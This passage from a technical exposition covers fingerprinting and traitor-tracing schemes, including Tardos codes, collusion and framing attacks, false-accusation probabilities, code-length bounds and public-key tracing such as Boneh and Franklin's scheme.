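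Suppose Ana has a 1 and Ben has a 0. If they write a 1, their total changes by 3 − ⅓ = +2⅔ when p = 0.1, but by −2⅔ when p = 0.9. They would like to write a 1 only when the bias is high. But a bias of 0.1 is as likely as 0.9 to give one of them a 1 and the other a 0, so they can't tell which it is from their own marks, and the gains and losses cancel on average.

The arcsine distribution makes this work for every mixture of marks. If x of the c colluders have a 1 and they write a 1, the average contribution of such positions to their total is

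(1/π) ∫ d/dp [pˣ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ˣ] dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

The integral is the difference between the values of pˣ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ˣ at the two ends. If the colluders have both symbols, the function is zero at both ends, so the contribution is zero. If they all have a 1, the function is pᶜ, which rises from 0 to 1, and the contribution is 1/π. The colluders' expected total is therefore about m/π whatever they do. The cutoff changes this only slightly. In the example, the total is about 68,000, or 6,800 per colluder, against a threshold of 4,200. A second exponential bound shows that the total rarely falls far enough below its average for every colluder to escape accusation.

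Extreme biases matter because they create positions in which large groups agree. If every bias were ½, ten colluders would share a 1 in only one position out of 1,024. With Tardos's biases they share a 1 in about 17 percent of positions, and they cannot change any of these. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) confirms that, for large coalitions, the arcsine distribution maximises the information the leaked word carries about its makers. The colluders' best reply is the interleaving attack, in which they copy each mark from a randomly chosen member.

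For a fixed limit c on coalition size, the cancellation doesn't require a continuous range of biases. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprinting codes using optimal finite random variables*, found small sets of biases that achieve it exactly for every coalition of up to c members. Two values, 0.211 and 0.789, are enough for four colluders, and five values are enough for ten. A distributor can also record exactly which of these values it used. It can't do this with Tardos's continuous biases, which have to be rounded, and nobody had analysed the effect of that rounding.

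This argument depends on the marking assumption, because the colluders' total rises only where they must leave a 1 in place. Nuida and colleagues' 2009 code tolerates changes to a small share of the marks on which the colluders agree. Steinke and Ullman allow for tampering in any fraction of positions below one half, but need a longer code. They give everybody the same mark in at least three quarters of the positions, and these dummy marks do not count towards anyone's score. The colluders cannot tell a dummy from a real mark on which they agree, so most of their tampering hits dummies.

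### What happens above the limit

The colluders' total score stays near 68,000 points however many of them there are, so a larger coalition has fewer points per member. Thirty colluders who use the interleaving attack score about 2,300 each, and the distributor will almost certainly accuse nobody. Cleo's risk is still below one in a billion, because the proof of that bound doesn't depend on the number of colluders. It uses the chosen limit c only to set the code length and the threshold.

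Even if all 999,999 other recipients colluded, Cleo would have the same protection. They could work out nearly every bias by counting their own 1s, but they would learn only how likely Cleo was to receive a 1 in each position, not which symbol she received.

Blayer and Tassa restate two theorems. The one about innocents holds for a coalition of "arbitrary size", while the one about catching a colluder holds only for coalitions within the limit. But their general definition of a secure scheme applies the limit to both guarantees, and the definition of soundness in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) also includes it. A reader who looked only at these definitions would conclude that innocents lose their protection when the coalition exceeds the limit.

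With the Reed–Solomon code in the previous section, one colluder above the limit was enough to frame somebody. Assigning the polynomials to recipients secretly and at random would not have prevented this. All 1,331 codewords were in use, so the colluders could pick any suitable one and be sure that it belonged to somebody, though they wouldn't have known whom. In Tardos's code, no public rule determines which codewords exist, and once the biases are fixed, the colluders' marks give no information about anybody else's.

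For the same reason, a coalition cannot cause a large number of innocents to be accused. Given the biases and the leaked word, the scores of different innocents are independent, so a false accusation against Cleo does not make one against Dan more likely. Steinke and Ullman use this to bound the number of innocents accused, and note that the bound still holds when the coalition exceeds the limit.

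Nuida and colleagues prove a stronger bound for their discrete code. It holds for any fixed list of biases and any leaked word made of 0s, 1s and unreadable marks, as long as the word is independent of the innocent's codeword. This is true even if more than c colluders made the word and broke the marking assumption. The bound also holds if the distributor rounds the scores to a few decimal places. Nuida and colleagues call such codes "almost false-charge free", whereas the staircase code has no such protection.

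The protection depends on the threshold. Nuida and colleagues (2009) drop it and accuse the recipient with the highest score. They prove that this never increases the probability of error, but they count accusing nobody and accusing an innocent as the same kind of error. Above the limit, the difference between these two errors is important. The next table compares the two rules for the example code with a million recipients and an interleaving attack.

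| Colluders | Average colluder's score | Rule with a threshold of 4,200 | Rule that names the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,800 | Accuses colluders | Accuses a colluder |
| 30 | 2,300 | Almost certainly accuses nobody | Accuses a colluder |
| 200 | 340 | Almost certainly accuses nobody | Very probably accuses an innocent |

With 200 colluders, the highest score among them is likely to be around 1,200. The highest score among the nearly one million innocents is typically about 1,600 and rarely falls below the colluders' highest. The 2009 security proof doesn't rule out an innocent outscoring every colluder, because it covers only coalitions within the limit.

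### If colluders learn codewords or biases

Everything so far relies on the leaked word being independent of the innocents' marks. Nuida and colleagues' 2009 paper states this as the "No Leakage Assumption", under which the leaked word must not depend on innocents' codewords or on the biases, except through what the colluders' own copies reveal. The distributor keeps the codewords secret to protect innocents and the biases secret so that it can catch colluders.

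Suppose ten colluders obtain Cleo's codeword, perhaps from the distributor's records or because the distributor used a predictable random number generator. They write Cleo's mark wherever their own copies differ. In the example code, Cleo's expected score is then about 56,000, more than 13 times the threshold. The colluders average only about 1,200 each, so they all escape. The eleven scores still add up to about 68,000, because the colluders have in effect made Cleo the eleventh member of the coalition. Knowing only about 16,000 of Cleo's 210,000 marks gives them an even chance of getting her accused.

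A coalition could also look at eleven people's copies and then leave one of those people out. The person left out may have taken no part in the leak, but the colluders know that person's marks, so the proof does not apply. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026), which uses Steinke and Ullman's code for a different purpose, explicitly excludes this case by requiring that the coalition be chosen before the first mark is issued and without reference to the random numbers behind the code.

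If the colluders learn only the biases, Cleo is still safe. The soundness proof treats the biases as fixed and averages only over her marks, so it holds even when the colluders know them. Completeness fails, however, because the colluders can now write a 1 only where it lowers their total. Two colluders can halve their expected total, and four can push it below zero. Ten colluders in the example would average about −11,000 each instead of 6,800, well below a typical innocent's score of around zero. A distributor may well store the biases and codewords together, in which case a thief would get both.

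### If the distributor reuses a code

A distributor may want to give each subscriber the same codeword in every film. If it publishes the results of its first trace, the colluders can use them to prepare the second leak, which may then no longer be independent of innocents' marks.

Suppose Cleo is very unlucky and scores above the threshold the first time. If the colluders put the same word into the second film, her score will be the same and the distributor will accuse her again. The second accusation adds no evidence against her, even though two accusations may look overwhelming.

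Publishing the scores would be worse. The colluders could release two copies that differ in a single mark, with a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. If Cleo's score is 3 points higher for the copy with the 1, she has a 1 in that position and its bias is 0.1. If her score is ⅓ lower, she has a 0. By repeating this, the colluders could read Cleo's codeword in every position where their own copies differ, which are the positions they need to frame her. A list of accused recipients reveals much less, but it still reveals something about anyone whose score is close to the threshold.

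The distributor can solve this problem by drawing new marks for each film. Cleo's new marks are then independent of everything the distributor has published, and each has an average score of zero as before. The dynamic version of Tardos's code also lets the distributor trace during a broadcast. The distributor releases the marks one at a time, compares them with the pirate copy as it appears, and cuts off any recipient whose score passes the threshold. According to *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011), the distributor can generate all the codewords in advance, provided that it sends each mark only when its turn comes.

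The dynamic version should catch every colluder, whereas the ordinary code is guaranteed to catch only one, as *Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes, Revisited* (2013) explains. A colluder who has been cut off receives no more marks, so later pirate copies no longer depend on that person's codeword and their score stops rising. The coalition's total score must keep growing as long as the pirate copies obey the marking assumption, so the remaining colluders' scores must account for the increase until they too pass the threshold.

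Innocents are slightly harder to protect because their scores must stay below the threshold throughout the broadcast, not only at the end. Steinke and Ullman handle this with Etemadi's inequality. The probability that a score ever passes the threshold is at most four times the largest probability, at any one moment, that its absolute value exceeds a quarter of the threshold. A suitably long code keeps this bound small. Their proof also covers coalitions of any size.

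Distributors can also use an accusation to improve later tests on the same leak. In *Iterative Single Tardos Decoder with Controlled Probability of False Positive*, Meerwald and Furon use the codewords of recipients already accused as extra information about how the leaked word was made, which makes it easier to separate the remaining colluders from innocents. If the first accusation is wrong, however, the later tests start from a false account of who was in the coalition, so the method has to control the risk of accusing an innocent in each round.

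### If the extracted marks depend on the suspect

The distributor can break independence without help from the colluders. A leaked film may be so compressed or distorted that some marks are hard to read. If an investigator suspects Cleo and settles the unclear marks by checking her copy, the extracted word depends on her codeword and the soundness proof no longer applies.

Each mark filled in this way adds about a third of a point to Cleo's score on average. In the example, about 13,000 such marks, only 6 percent of the total, would take a typical innocent from zero to the threshold. This would happen to any innocent the investigator chose to suspect. To avoid this, the distributor has to extract the word before comparing it with anybody's codeword, and record any marks it cannot read as unreadable, so that the original score ignores them.

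Reading the same file in several ways is a milder form of the same mistake. If the distributor runs 100 versions of its extraction software and accuses anyone who passes the threshold in at least one, each innocent's risk may be up to 100 times higher. That risk is easy to calculate if the distributor fixes the 100 versions in advance, but the proof gives no bound if the distributor keeps adjusting the software until somebody's score passes the threshold.

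## Code length, thresholds and what an accusation is worth

With Tardos's code, a distributor can make each innocent recipient's risk of false accusation as small as it likes by adding marks. But a film has room for only a limited number of marks, and withstanding more colluders uses them up quickly. Making false accusations rarer requires comparatively few additional marks.

### Why length grows with the square of the coalition

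Under the symmetric version of Tardos's score, the colluders' total rises by about 0.64 points per mark (2/π) whatever they do. After m marks, each of c colluders therefore has 0.64m/c points on average. An innocent's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of √m. Simone and Škorić (2011), in *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes*, derive the code length from these facts. If the threshold is z standard deviations above zero, the average colluder reaches it when

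0.64m/c ≥ z√m, which means m ≥ 2.47z²c².

Doubling the coalition size c halves each colluder's share of the score, so the distributor needs four times as many marks. This is because the share grows in proportion to the number of marks m, while the spread of innocent recipients' scores grows only in proportion to √m. The permitted risk ε to each innocent recipient affects the code's length much less. If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold z, measured in standard deviations, satisfies z² somewhat below 2 ln(1/ε), so a length of (π²/2)c² ln(1/ε) is enough. Cutting the risk a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, lengthens the code by only 50%.

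Peikert and colleagues showed that the length of any binary code must grow with the square of the number of colluders, at least when ε is extremely small. Their proof extends their attack on the staircase code to every code. For example, if any ten of eleven recipients collude, then at each position they write a 1 with probability 2 percent if one of them has a 1, 8 percent if two do, 18 percent for three, 32 percent for four and 50 percent for five.

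Suppose four of the eleven have a 1 in some position. If the person outside the coalition is one of those four, the colluders see three 1s and write a 1 with probability 18 percent. Otherwise they see four, and the probability is 32 percent. Before accusing anyone, the distributor has to use such differences to rule out that the accused was the one outside. In larger coalitions the differences shrink in proportion to 1/c. The evidence from each mark depends on the square of the difference, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/c², while the distributor needs total evidence in proportion to log(1/ε).

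The proof requires ln(1/ε) to exceed a constant times k ln c, where k is the number of different patterns that the eleven recipients' marks form across the positions. Tardos's code for ten colluders contains almost all 2,048 possible patterns, so even if the constant were 1, ln(1/ε) would have to exceed 4,700. At a risk of one in a billion, ln(1/ε) is only 21. Tardos's own lower bound, also proportional to c² log(1/ε), covers what Blayer and Tassa call "sufficiently small (yet reasonable)" error probabilities. It applies to alphabets of any size if colluders can write arbitrary or unreadable symbols where their copies differ.

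### How the constant fell

Suppose a distributor has a million recipients and wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. Dividing that risk equally gives each person a false-accusation probability of ε = 10⁻⁹. Then ln(1/ε) is about 20.7, which Tardos's construction rounds up to 21. For c = 10 colluders, c² is 100, so the code length is 2,100 times the construction's constant factor.

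| Analysis | Constant | Marks for 10 colluders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos, original score | 100 | 210,000 | Proved |
| Škorić and colleagues, original score | 42.8 | 90,000 | Proved for 10 colluders |
| Blayer and Tassa, original score | About 25 | About 52,000 | Proved |
| Symmetric score, any limit from 2 up | Under 24 | Under 50,400 | Proved |
| Original score, bell curve assumed | 2π² ≈ 19.7 | 41,000 | Approximation for large coalitions |
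| Symmetric score, large coalitions | π²/2 ≈ 4.93 | 10,400 | Proved only as c grows without limit |
| Capacity | 2 | 4,200 | Limit for large coalitions |

Simone and Škorić give two reasons why Tardos's constant was so high. First, his proof tied the chance of missing every colluder to the chance of accusing an innocent recipient, and made the former far smaller. In this example, the chance of missing all ten colluders would be at most about 3 × 10⁻²³, a much stricter limit than anyone needs. Second, the original score ignored every position where the leaked word has a 0.

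Škorić and colleagues treated the chance of accusing an innocent recipient separately from the chance of catching nobody. Their figure of 42.8 allows a 44 percent chance of catching nobody. Blayer and Tassa also separated the two errors, and they retuned the seven constants that Tardos had chosen for convenience. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* combined Blayer and Tassa's analysis with the symmetric score.

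The two rows for the symmetric score differ so much because the first has to cover coalitions of two. The constant falls slowly towards 4.93 as the limit rises. Its excess over 4.93 shrinks as c^(−1/3), so the limit has to grow eightfold to halve that excess. The figure of 10,400 marks for ten colluders is therefore an unproven estimate.

Capacity is the highest rate at which marks can identify recipients while both kinds of error vanish as the code gets longer. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* proves that capacity falls with the square of the coalition size. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) expresses this result as a minimum constant of 2 for large coalitions, and reports that no practical scheme had reached it. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (2014) presented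 scoring rules designed to reach that minimum. These results concern the limit of large coalitions, so they do not guarantee that 4,200 marks would be enough for ten colluders.

Simulations suggest that the finite proofs are pessimistic. With 100 recipients, 20 colluders and a 1 percent limit on each error, Blayer and Tassa found that a constant of 6.4 was enough, though their proof required 38. But they tried only four attacks and tested no false-accusation rate below 1 in 200 per investigation, so their simulations cannot show what happens at a rate of one in a billion.

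More versions of each mark also shorten the code, if colluders can use only the versions in their own copies. The constant in the code length falls from 4.93 with two versions to about 3.1 with three and 1.0 with ten, according to Simone and Škorić's bell-curve formula.

### What fits into a film

According to Škorić and colleagues, a typical system can reliably extract about seven bits per minute of video, a figure they take from a 2007 specification for digital cinema. A two-hour film then carries 840 binary marks. By the π²/2 estimate, keeping each innocent recipient's risk of false accusation at 10⁻⁹ takes about 415 marks for two colluders and 933 for three, so the film can withstand only two. Withstanding ten would require about 25 hours of video, or 500 hours with Tardos's original constant.

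Accepting a risk of 10⁻⁶ per person would be a poor trade-off. It would raise the limit from two colluders to three, but the distributor would have to expect up to one false accusation in every investigation.

Combining films works better. Ten freshly marked films carry 8,400 marks in total, enough for about nine colluders if the same people leak all ten and the distributor adds up each recipient's scores. As with repeated readings of a single file, the distributor has to decide in advance which films to count, because ten films allow 1,023 selections and trying many of them raises the chance of accusing an innocent recipient.

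### Three error rates

A risk of 10⁻⁹ applies to one innocent recipient in one investigation. In an investigation with a million recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent is at most 10⁻³. This bound is the sum of the individual risks, and it holds even if the errors are related. A distributor who runs 1,000 such investigations must allow for an expected total of one false accusation. If the errors are independent and each risk is at its maximum, the chance of at least one false accusation is 63 percent.

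Keeping the risk of a false accusation across the entire programme to 1 in 1,000 requires a risk of 10⁻¹² per person per investigation. This makes the code only a third longer, because its length depends on the logarithm of the risk per person.

The literature uses ε for different error rates, which are easy to confuse. In Blayer and Tassa's definition of an ε-secure scheme, ε bounds the probability of accusing any innocent recipient, while in the theorem they restate from Tardos it bounds the probability of accusing one particular innocent recipient. A distributor who wants the first probability to be at most 10⁻³, but puts that number into the theorem's formula, gets a code only a third as long as it should be and could accuse about 1,000 innocent recipients in a single investigation.

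Tolerating a high chance of missing the colluders also increases the risk of a false accusation over time. Blayer and Tassa suggest that a 75 percent chance of missing the whole coalition may be acceptable, because the distributor would still catch someone after four leaks on average. But each leak requires an investigation, and four investigations with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a false accusation each carry a combined risk of up to 4 in 1,000.

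### Why one in a million is weak evidence

Suppose a tracing rule accuses any given innocent recipient with probability 10⁻⁶. The distributor can correctly tell a court that an innocent person had only a one-in-a-million chance of being accused, but this does not make the accused almost certainly guilty. Among a million recipients, the rule accuses an average of one innocent person per investigation. If it also correctly accuses one colluder in half of investigations, 1,000 investigations produce about 1,000 false accusations and 500 correct ones.

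The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how often the investigated file came from a recipient, rather than from a stolen master copy or an independent recording. The following table shows this share, still assuming that the rule leads to the accusation of one colluder in half of the cases where the file came from a recipient.

| Risk to each innocent | Every file came from recipients | One file in ten came from recipients |
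|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 33% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% | 98% |

Other evidence can greatly change the weight of an accusation. If only ten people had access to the film before it leaked, a positive result from a test with a 10⁻⁶ risk of false accusation is very strong evidence against one of them. This holds only if the distributor narrowed the list without using the marks. Picking the ten highest scorers and then testing them with the same scores adds no evidence.

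The further a score exceeds the threshold, the less likely an innocent recipient is to reach it by chance. The bound in Tardos's proof can be adjusted to any score S fixed in advance. For a code with m marks, the probability that a particular innocent recipient reaches S is then at most e^(−S²/4m). In the original code with 210,000 marks, that is about 10⁻⁹ at the threshold of 4,200 and 10⁻²⁴ at 6,800, the average score of ten colluders. At the higher score, other errors are a greater worry than chance resemblance. For example, if the distributor had sent one copy in 1,000 to the wrong person, about one in 1,000 traces to the correct copy would still lead to the wrong name, however long the code.

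### Estimating very small probabilities

The shortest code lengths in the table of constants either rely on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve or are close to what that assumption predicts. A score is the sum of many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is bell-shaped near the middle. But the distributor needs to know how likely a score is to fall six standard deviations from the mean, where the theorem may not yet apply.

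A single mark can add a lot to an innocent recipient's score. Under the density that Škorić and colleagues calculate for positions where the leaked word has a 1, about one mark in 5,000 adds more than 10 points. Under a bell curve with the same standard deviation, fewer than one in 10²³ would. Tardos's cutoff on the biases limits the largest contributions, and averaging over a long code reduces their effect, but a short code may not have enough marks for the averaging to work.

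A distributor cannot assume that the bell-curve approximation errs on the safe side. Simone and Škorić tested it on marks with three versions, with three colluders who always chose the version most common among their copies. Keeping the risk of a false accusation to 10⁻¹⁰ required a threshold of 10.4 standard deviations, whereas the bell curve gives 6.36. For binary marks and colluders who copy each mark from a random member, the bell curve often overestimated the risk. These calculations used slightly less extreme biases than Tardos's, so they are only a guide to his original code.

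An exponential bound like the one in Tardos's proof is always safe, but it makes codes longer than necessary. Simone and Škorić instead calculate the tail from the Fourier transform of one mark's contribution. Adding independent contributions multiplies their transforms, so they raise the single-mark transform to the power m and convert it back into a probability. The result is the bell-curve value plus a series of corrections that shrink as the code gets longer. Stopping the series too early makes the calculated probabilities fluctuate wildly.

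A third method uses the leaked copy itself. In *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, Meerwald and Furon (2011) keep the leaked word and the biases fixed and generate new codewords that were never given to any recipient. The scores of these codewords therefore show how high an innocent recipient can score against this leak. The distributor doesn't need to know how many colluders there were or what they did.

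For a million recipients and a total false-accusation risk of 10⁻⁴, only one innocent score in 10¹⁰ may exceed the threshold. Estimating that threshold by generating 10¹⁰ codewords one by one would take too long, so rare-event simulation typically breaks such a problem into stages. If one in ten of the remaining scores passes each stage, ten stages correspond to a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Meerwald and Furon calculated a confidence interval for their estimate and used its upper end as the threshold to protect innocent recipients from sampling error. They also re-examined an earlier study and concluded that its thresholds did not seem to control false accusations under the symmetric score.

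### Scoring groups of recipients

The rules so far score one recipient at a time. A joint decoder scores groups of two or more by how well their codewords together explain the leaked word. Two colluders may each look only mildly suspicious even when their codewords together explain the leak very well.

A million recipients form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so keeping the total risk at 1 in 1,000 requires a risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each innocent pair. Scoring every pair would take too long, so Meerwald and Furon first use individual scores to draw up a shortlist, then score groups of two to five people from it. They still divide the total risk by the number of possible groups among all recipients. Counting only groups from the shortlist would be wrong because the people on it were selected for their high scores.

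Meerwald and Furon estimated the code lengths below by simulation, for a million recipients and a total error of 1 in 1,000. The adaptive score is also calculated for one person at a time, but the tracer first infers from the leaked word how the colluders probably made it.

| Colluders | π²/2 estimate | Symmetric score | Adaptive score | Joint decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 415 | 416 | 368 | 304 |
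| 3 | 933 | 864 | 776 | 584 |
| 4 | 1,658 | 1,472 | 1,152 | 904 |
| 8 | 6,632 | 5,248 | 3,712 | 2,688 |

By these figures, the 840 marks in the film could withstand three colluders instead of two. However, the simulated colluders used the attack that works best against individual scoring. Meerwald and Furon found that the joint decoder does considerably worse against the interleaving attack (copying each mark from a random member) when there are many colluders. In the limit of large coalitions, joint decoding has no advantage against the colluders' best attack, according to *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014). A companion paper of the same title and year shows that joint decoding can still shorten the code considerably if the colluders choose a weaker attack.

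Group scores create a new danger for innocents, because a colluder can raise the score of a group that includes them. The first of those two papers could not prove that such mixed groups stay below the threshold. Meerwald and Furon therefore test each member of the top group separately, treating the others as known colluders, and accuse only those whose individual scores pass a second threshold.

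This second test is not a complete safeguard, since the other members are in the group partly because their marks fit well with the suspect's. The procedure also reuses the full risk budget at each group size. In the experiments, the total rate of false accusations stayed at the intended 1 in 1,000, but a distributor who wants a guarantee should divide the budget among the stages.

### Tracing while the broadcast continues

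The dynamic version of Tardos's code disconnects recipients during the broadcast as soon as their scores pass the threshold. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) reports that for large coalitions this needs no more marks than the ordinary code.

Protecting innocent recipients during these repeated checks takes few extra marks. Successive scores are closely related, so the chances of a false accusation at each of the 840 checks mostly overlap, and adding them up to get a bound 840 times larger overstates the risk. For a score that behaves like a symmetric random walk, the probability of ever crossing the threshold is at most about twice the probability of being above it at the end. The distributor can offset this factor of two by lengthening the code by about 3 percent.

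Other sequential schemes avoid the risk of false accusation, provided the pirates cannot produce a version that none of them received. The distributor sends different versions of a segment to different groups, sees which version the pirates retransmit, and regroups the recipients for the next segment until it has isolated a colluder. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* lists deterministic schemes that need only c + 1 versions for c colluders. Ten colluders would require 11 versions, compared with 211 in the earlier example of a code fixed in advance.

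Sequential tracing makes a false accusation harder to correct, because the distributor disconnects the recipient immediately. Someone who reviews the evidence after the broadcast can restore service, but the innocent recipient will have missed the rest of the film.

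## Tracing the keys inside a pirate decoder

When a distributor finds a pirate decoder for an encrypted broadcast, it has to work out whose keys the decoder contains, often without being able to open it. Some schemes protect innocent recipients only if no more than c recipients collude. Others protect them against coalitions of any size, but that guarantee depends on the strength of the encryption.

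### One broadcast, many keys

The distributor encrypts the film once for all recipients, under a random session key that changes often. Before each stretch of film, it sends a header from which every recipient can recover the current session key. The simplest header contains the session key encrypted separately under each recipient's personal key. With a million recipients and 16 bytes per encryption, this header takes up 16 megabytes. If the key changes once a minute, the headers alone use about two megabits per second.

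The other schemes shorten the header of this simple scheme, and the difficulty is to keep recipients distinguishable while they share parts of it.

### Counting keys in a table

Chor and colleagues arrange the keys in a table, as Chen (2000) describes in *A Survey on Traitor Tracing Schemes*. In the version that keeps the assignment of keys secret, each row has 4c keys, and each recipient gets one key from every row, chosen at random. The distributor splits the session key into one share per row, and rebuilding it requires all the shares. It encrypts each share separately under every key in its row. Each recipient can therefore decrypt one copy of each share, and a decoder needs at least one key from each row.

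Chen's formulas give 399 rows of 40 keys for a million recipients, at most 10 colluders and a 1 in 1,000 risk of accusing anyone innocent. Each recipient holds 399 keys, and the header contains 15,960 encryptions instead of a million.

To find the decoder's key in a given row, the distributor sends it test headers, replacing the encryption under the row's first key with junk, then the encryptions under the first two keys, and so on. The decoder stops working when the junk reaches a key it relies on. The distributor repeats this for every row to get a list of 399 keys, then counts how many of them each recipient holds.

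Ten colluders supplied all 399 keys, so at least one of them supplied 40 or more. Cleo is innocent, and the colluders don't know which of the 40 keys in each row is hers. Her key therefore matches by chance with probability 1/40 per row, which gives her about 10 matches on average. She would need four times as many to be suspected. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent events strays above its average, puts the probability of that many matches below one in a billion. The exact binomial figure is under one in a trillion.

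Cleo's chance of a match in each row is 1/40, however many people built the decoder. If the distributor accuses only recipients with at least 40 matches, she is still protected when the number of colluders exceeds the collusion limit, as she is with Tardos's code. Under the rule in Chen's survey, however, the distributor always accuses the recipient with the most matches. With 100 colluders, each colluder would have about 14 matches on average, while the highest count among a million innocent recipients would be about 28.

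Chen prefers schemes that stay secure even if the table showing who holds which key is public, as long as the keys themselves are secret. Such an open table needs 2c² keys per row and many more rows. In the example, it has 8,770 rows of 200 keys, so the header contains 1.75 million encryptions, more than in the simple scheme. With a suitable table, no coalition of up to 10 can make an innocent recipient the best match for the decoder's keys, but 16 colluders can frame almost anyone this way. In about 676 rows, at least one of them holds the victim's key, and they put that key in the decoder. If they divide the other rows evenly among themselves, each colluder matches the decoder in only about 590 rows.

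Chen also warns that a decoder with several keys from one row can decrypt the share with each of them, compare the results and stop working if they differ. This check doesn't help the colluders if the distributor can reset the decoder after each test. The results first differ when the junk reaches a key that the decoder contains, so the distributor can identify that key from the point at which the decoder stops. The check becomes a real obstacle if the decoder keeps a record of the test and shuts down permanently.

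### Threshold tracing

The original schemes are designed to trace any decoder whose success rate is more than negligible. Naor and Pinkas consider this requirement too strict. If a broadcaster encrypts each minute of a programme separately, a decoder that works 90 percent of the time misses one minute in ten, and few people would pay for it. Naor and Pinkas's threshold schemes trace only decoders that succeed more often than a chosen rate q.

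This makes a much shorter header possible. The distributor picks one row of the table at random and encrypts the session key under only that row's 4c keys. Recipients have a key in every row, so they can always decrypt the session key. A decoder with keys from only half the rows fails half the time. To exceed the rate q, colluders must include keys from more than a fraction q of the rows in the decoder, which gives the distributor enough keys to count.

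Naor and Pinkas calculated the overhead for a million recipients, 1,000 colluders, a threshold of 75 percent and a risk of false identification of about 1 in 1,000. The table adds the simple scheme for comparison.

| Scheme | Keys per recipient | Encryptions in the header |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each recipient | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Best scheme without a threshold | 496 | 21,270,000 |
| Threshold, shortest header | 53,000 | 4,000 |
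| Threshold, compromise | 10,000 | 64,500 |
| Threshold, fewest keys | 380 | 1,290,000 |

At this collusion limit, the best scheme without a threshold has 21 times the broadcast overhead of giving everybody a separate key. The threshold makes key tables worthwhile against large coalitions.

Ignoring weak decoders puts no innocent recipient at risk, provided that the distributor accuses nobody when it finds too few keys. But colluders could exploit this by selling two programs, each with the keys for half the rows, that together decrypt everything. A distributor that captured only one might be unable to trace it.

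### Boneh and Franklin's public-key scheme

Key tables become inefficient partly because the header grows with the logarithm of the number of recipients. In *An Efficient Public Key Traitor Tracing Scheme*, Boneh and Franklin used algebra to remove this dependence. Their scheme also has a public encryption key, so anyone can broadcast to the recipients.

The scheme works in a group where discrete logarithms are hard to compute, meaning that nobody can feasibly find x from g and gˣ. The public key consists of group elements y and h₁, …, h₂c. A decryption key is any list of 2c numbers (δ₁, …, δ₂c) for which

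h₁^δ₁ × h₂^δ₂ × … × h₂c^δ₂c = y.

To send a message M, the broadcaster picks a random number a and transmits M·yᵃ together with h₁ᵃ, …, h₂cᵃ. A recipient raises each hⱼᵃ to the power δⱼ and multiplies the results to get yᵃ, then divides M·yᵃ by it to recover M. Many different lists of exponents δⱼ give the same yᵃ, so every recipient can have their own.

The ciphertext has 2c + 1 group elements regardless of the number of recipients, where c is the limit (Boneh and Franklin call it k). A limit of 20 gives 41 elements. Each recipient's list is a secret multiple of a public codeword, so the recipient has to keep only one number secret, which can be as short as 160 bits.

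Colluders can make new keys by taking weighted averages of their own, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Boneh and Franklin prove that fewer than 2c colluders who found any other kind of key could also compute discrete logarithms. They derive the codewords from a Reed–Solomon code so that any 2c of them are linearly independent. If two different groups of at most c recipients could both have produced the same pirate key, subtracting one combination from the other would give a linear relation among at most 2c codewords, which their independence rules out. Only one group therefore fits, and an error-correction algorithm finds it quickly.

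Once the distributor has extracted the pirate key, the tracing algorithm identifies every recipient whose key was used to make it, and no innocent recipient. It does so with no probability of error, provided that at most c recipients colluded and discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

A single extra colluder can reverse this result. In a simplified example with a limit of one colluder, a pair (s, t) is a valid key if s + 2t = 12, using ordinary numbers where the real scheme calculates modulo a large prime. Each person's key is a multiple of their public codeword. Ana has codeword (1, 1) and key (4, 4), Ben has codeword (2, 1) and key (6, 3), and Cleo has codeword (4, 1) and key (8, 2). Ana and Ben don't know the equation, but all valid keys lie on one line, which they can work out from their own two keys. They then find the point on that line that is a multiple of Cleo's codeword. This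 point is twice Ben's key minus Ana's, or (8, 2), which is Cleo's key.

The same algebra works for any limit c. The codewords of c + 1 colluders and any c innocents each have only 2c coordinates, so some linear relation connects these 2c + 1 codewords. The colluders move their own terms to one side and, except in a vanishingly rare case, can scale them into a working key. This key is also a combination of the innocents' keys, and the tracing algorithm names the innocents because they are the smaller group. With a limit of 20, 21 colluders can get 20 innocent people of their choice accused and avoid being named.

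Boneh and Franklin state that tracing may fail above the limit. For coalitions of up to 2c − 1, they suggest list decoding, which would give the investigator a list of "leads" that includes the real colluders. Innocents can be on such a list, so it cannot support an accusation without other evidence. The list-decoding algorithm they cite, by Guruswami and Sudan, also helps little with large audiences. For a million recipients and a limit of 20, its error bound still allows only 20 colluders.

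### Decoders without a recognisable key

The promise also depends on extracting a key of the expected form, and a pirate decoder doesn't have to contain one. Kurosawa and Desmedt had proved for an earlier scheme that colluders could not compute another recipient's key. Boneh and Franklin showed that the colluders could still compute a string that decrypts every broadcast but is nobody's key. Coalitions with no member in common could produce the same string, so it identified no one. Chabanne and colleagues broke a later scheme by To, Safavi-Naini and Zhang in a similar way. A single recipient could combine their key with public information to make a decoder that any other recipient could equally have made.

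Black-box tracing avoids the problem because the distributor looks only at how the decoder responds to test ciphertexts. Boneh and Franklin can do this efficiently if the decoder uses one fixed key. If it switches between several, they can only test whether it contains keys from a suspected group. The distributor sends a malformed ciphertext that all the suspects' keys would decrypt to the same wrong answer. If the decoder keeps giving that answer, it contains a key from at least one suspect, but not necessarily from all of them. A distributor without suspects would have to try every group, and a million recipients can form about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ groups of 20.

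### Removing recipients one at a time

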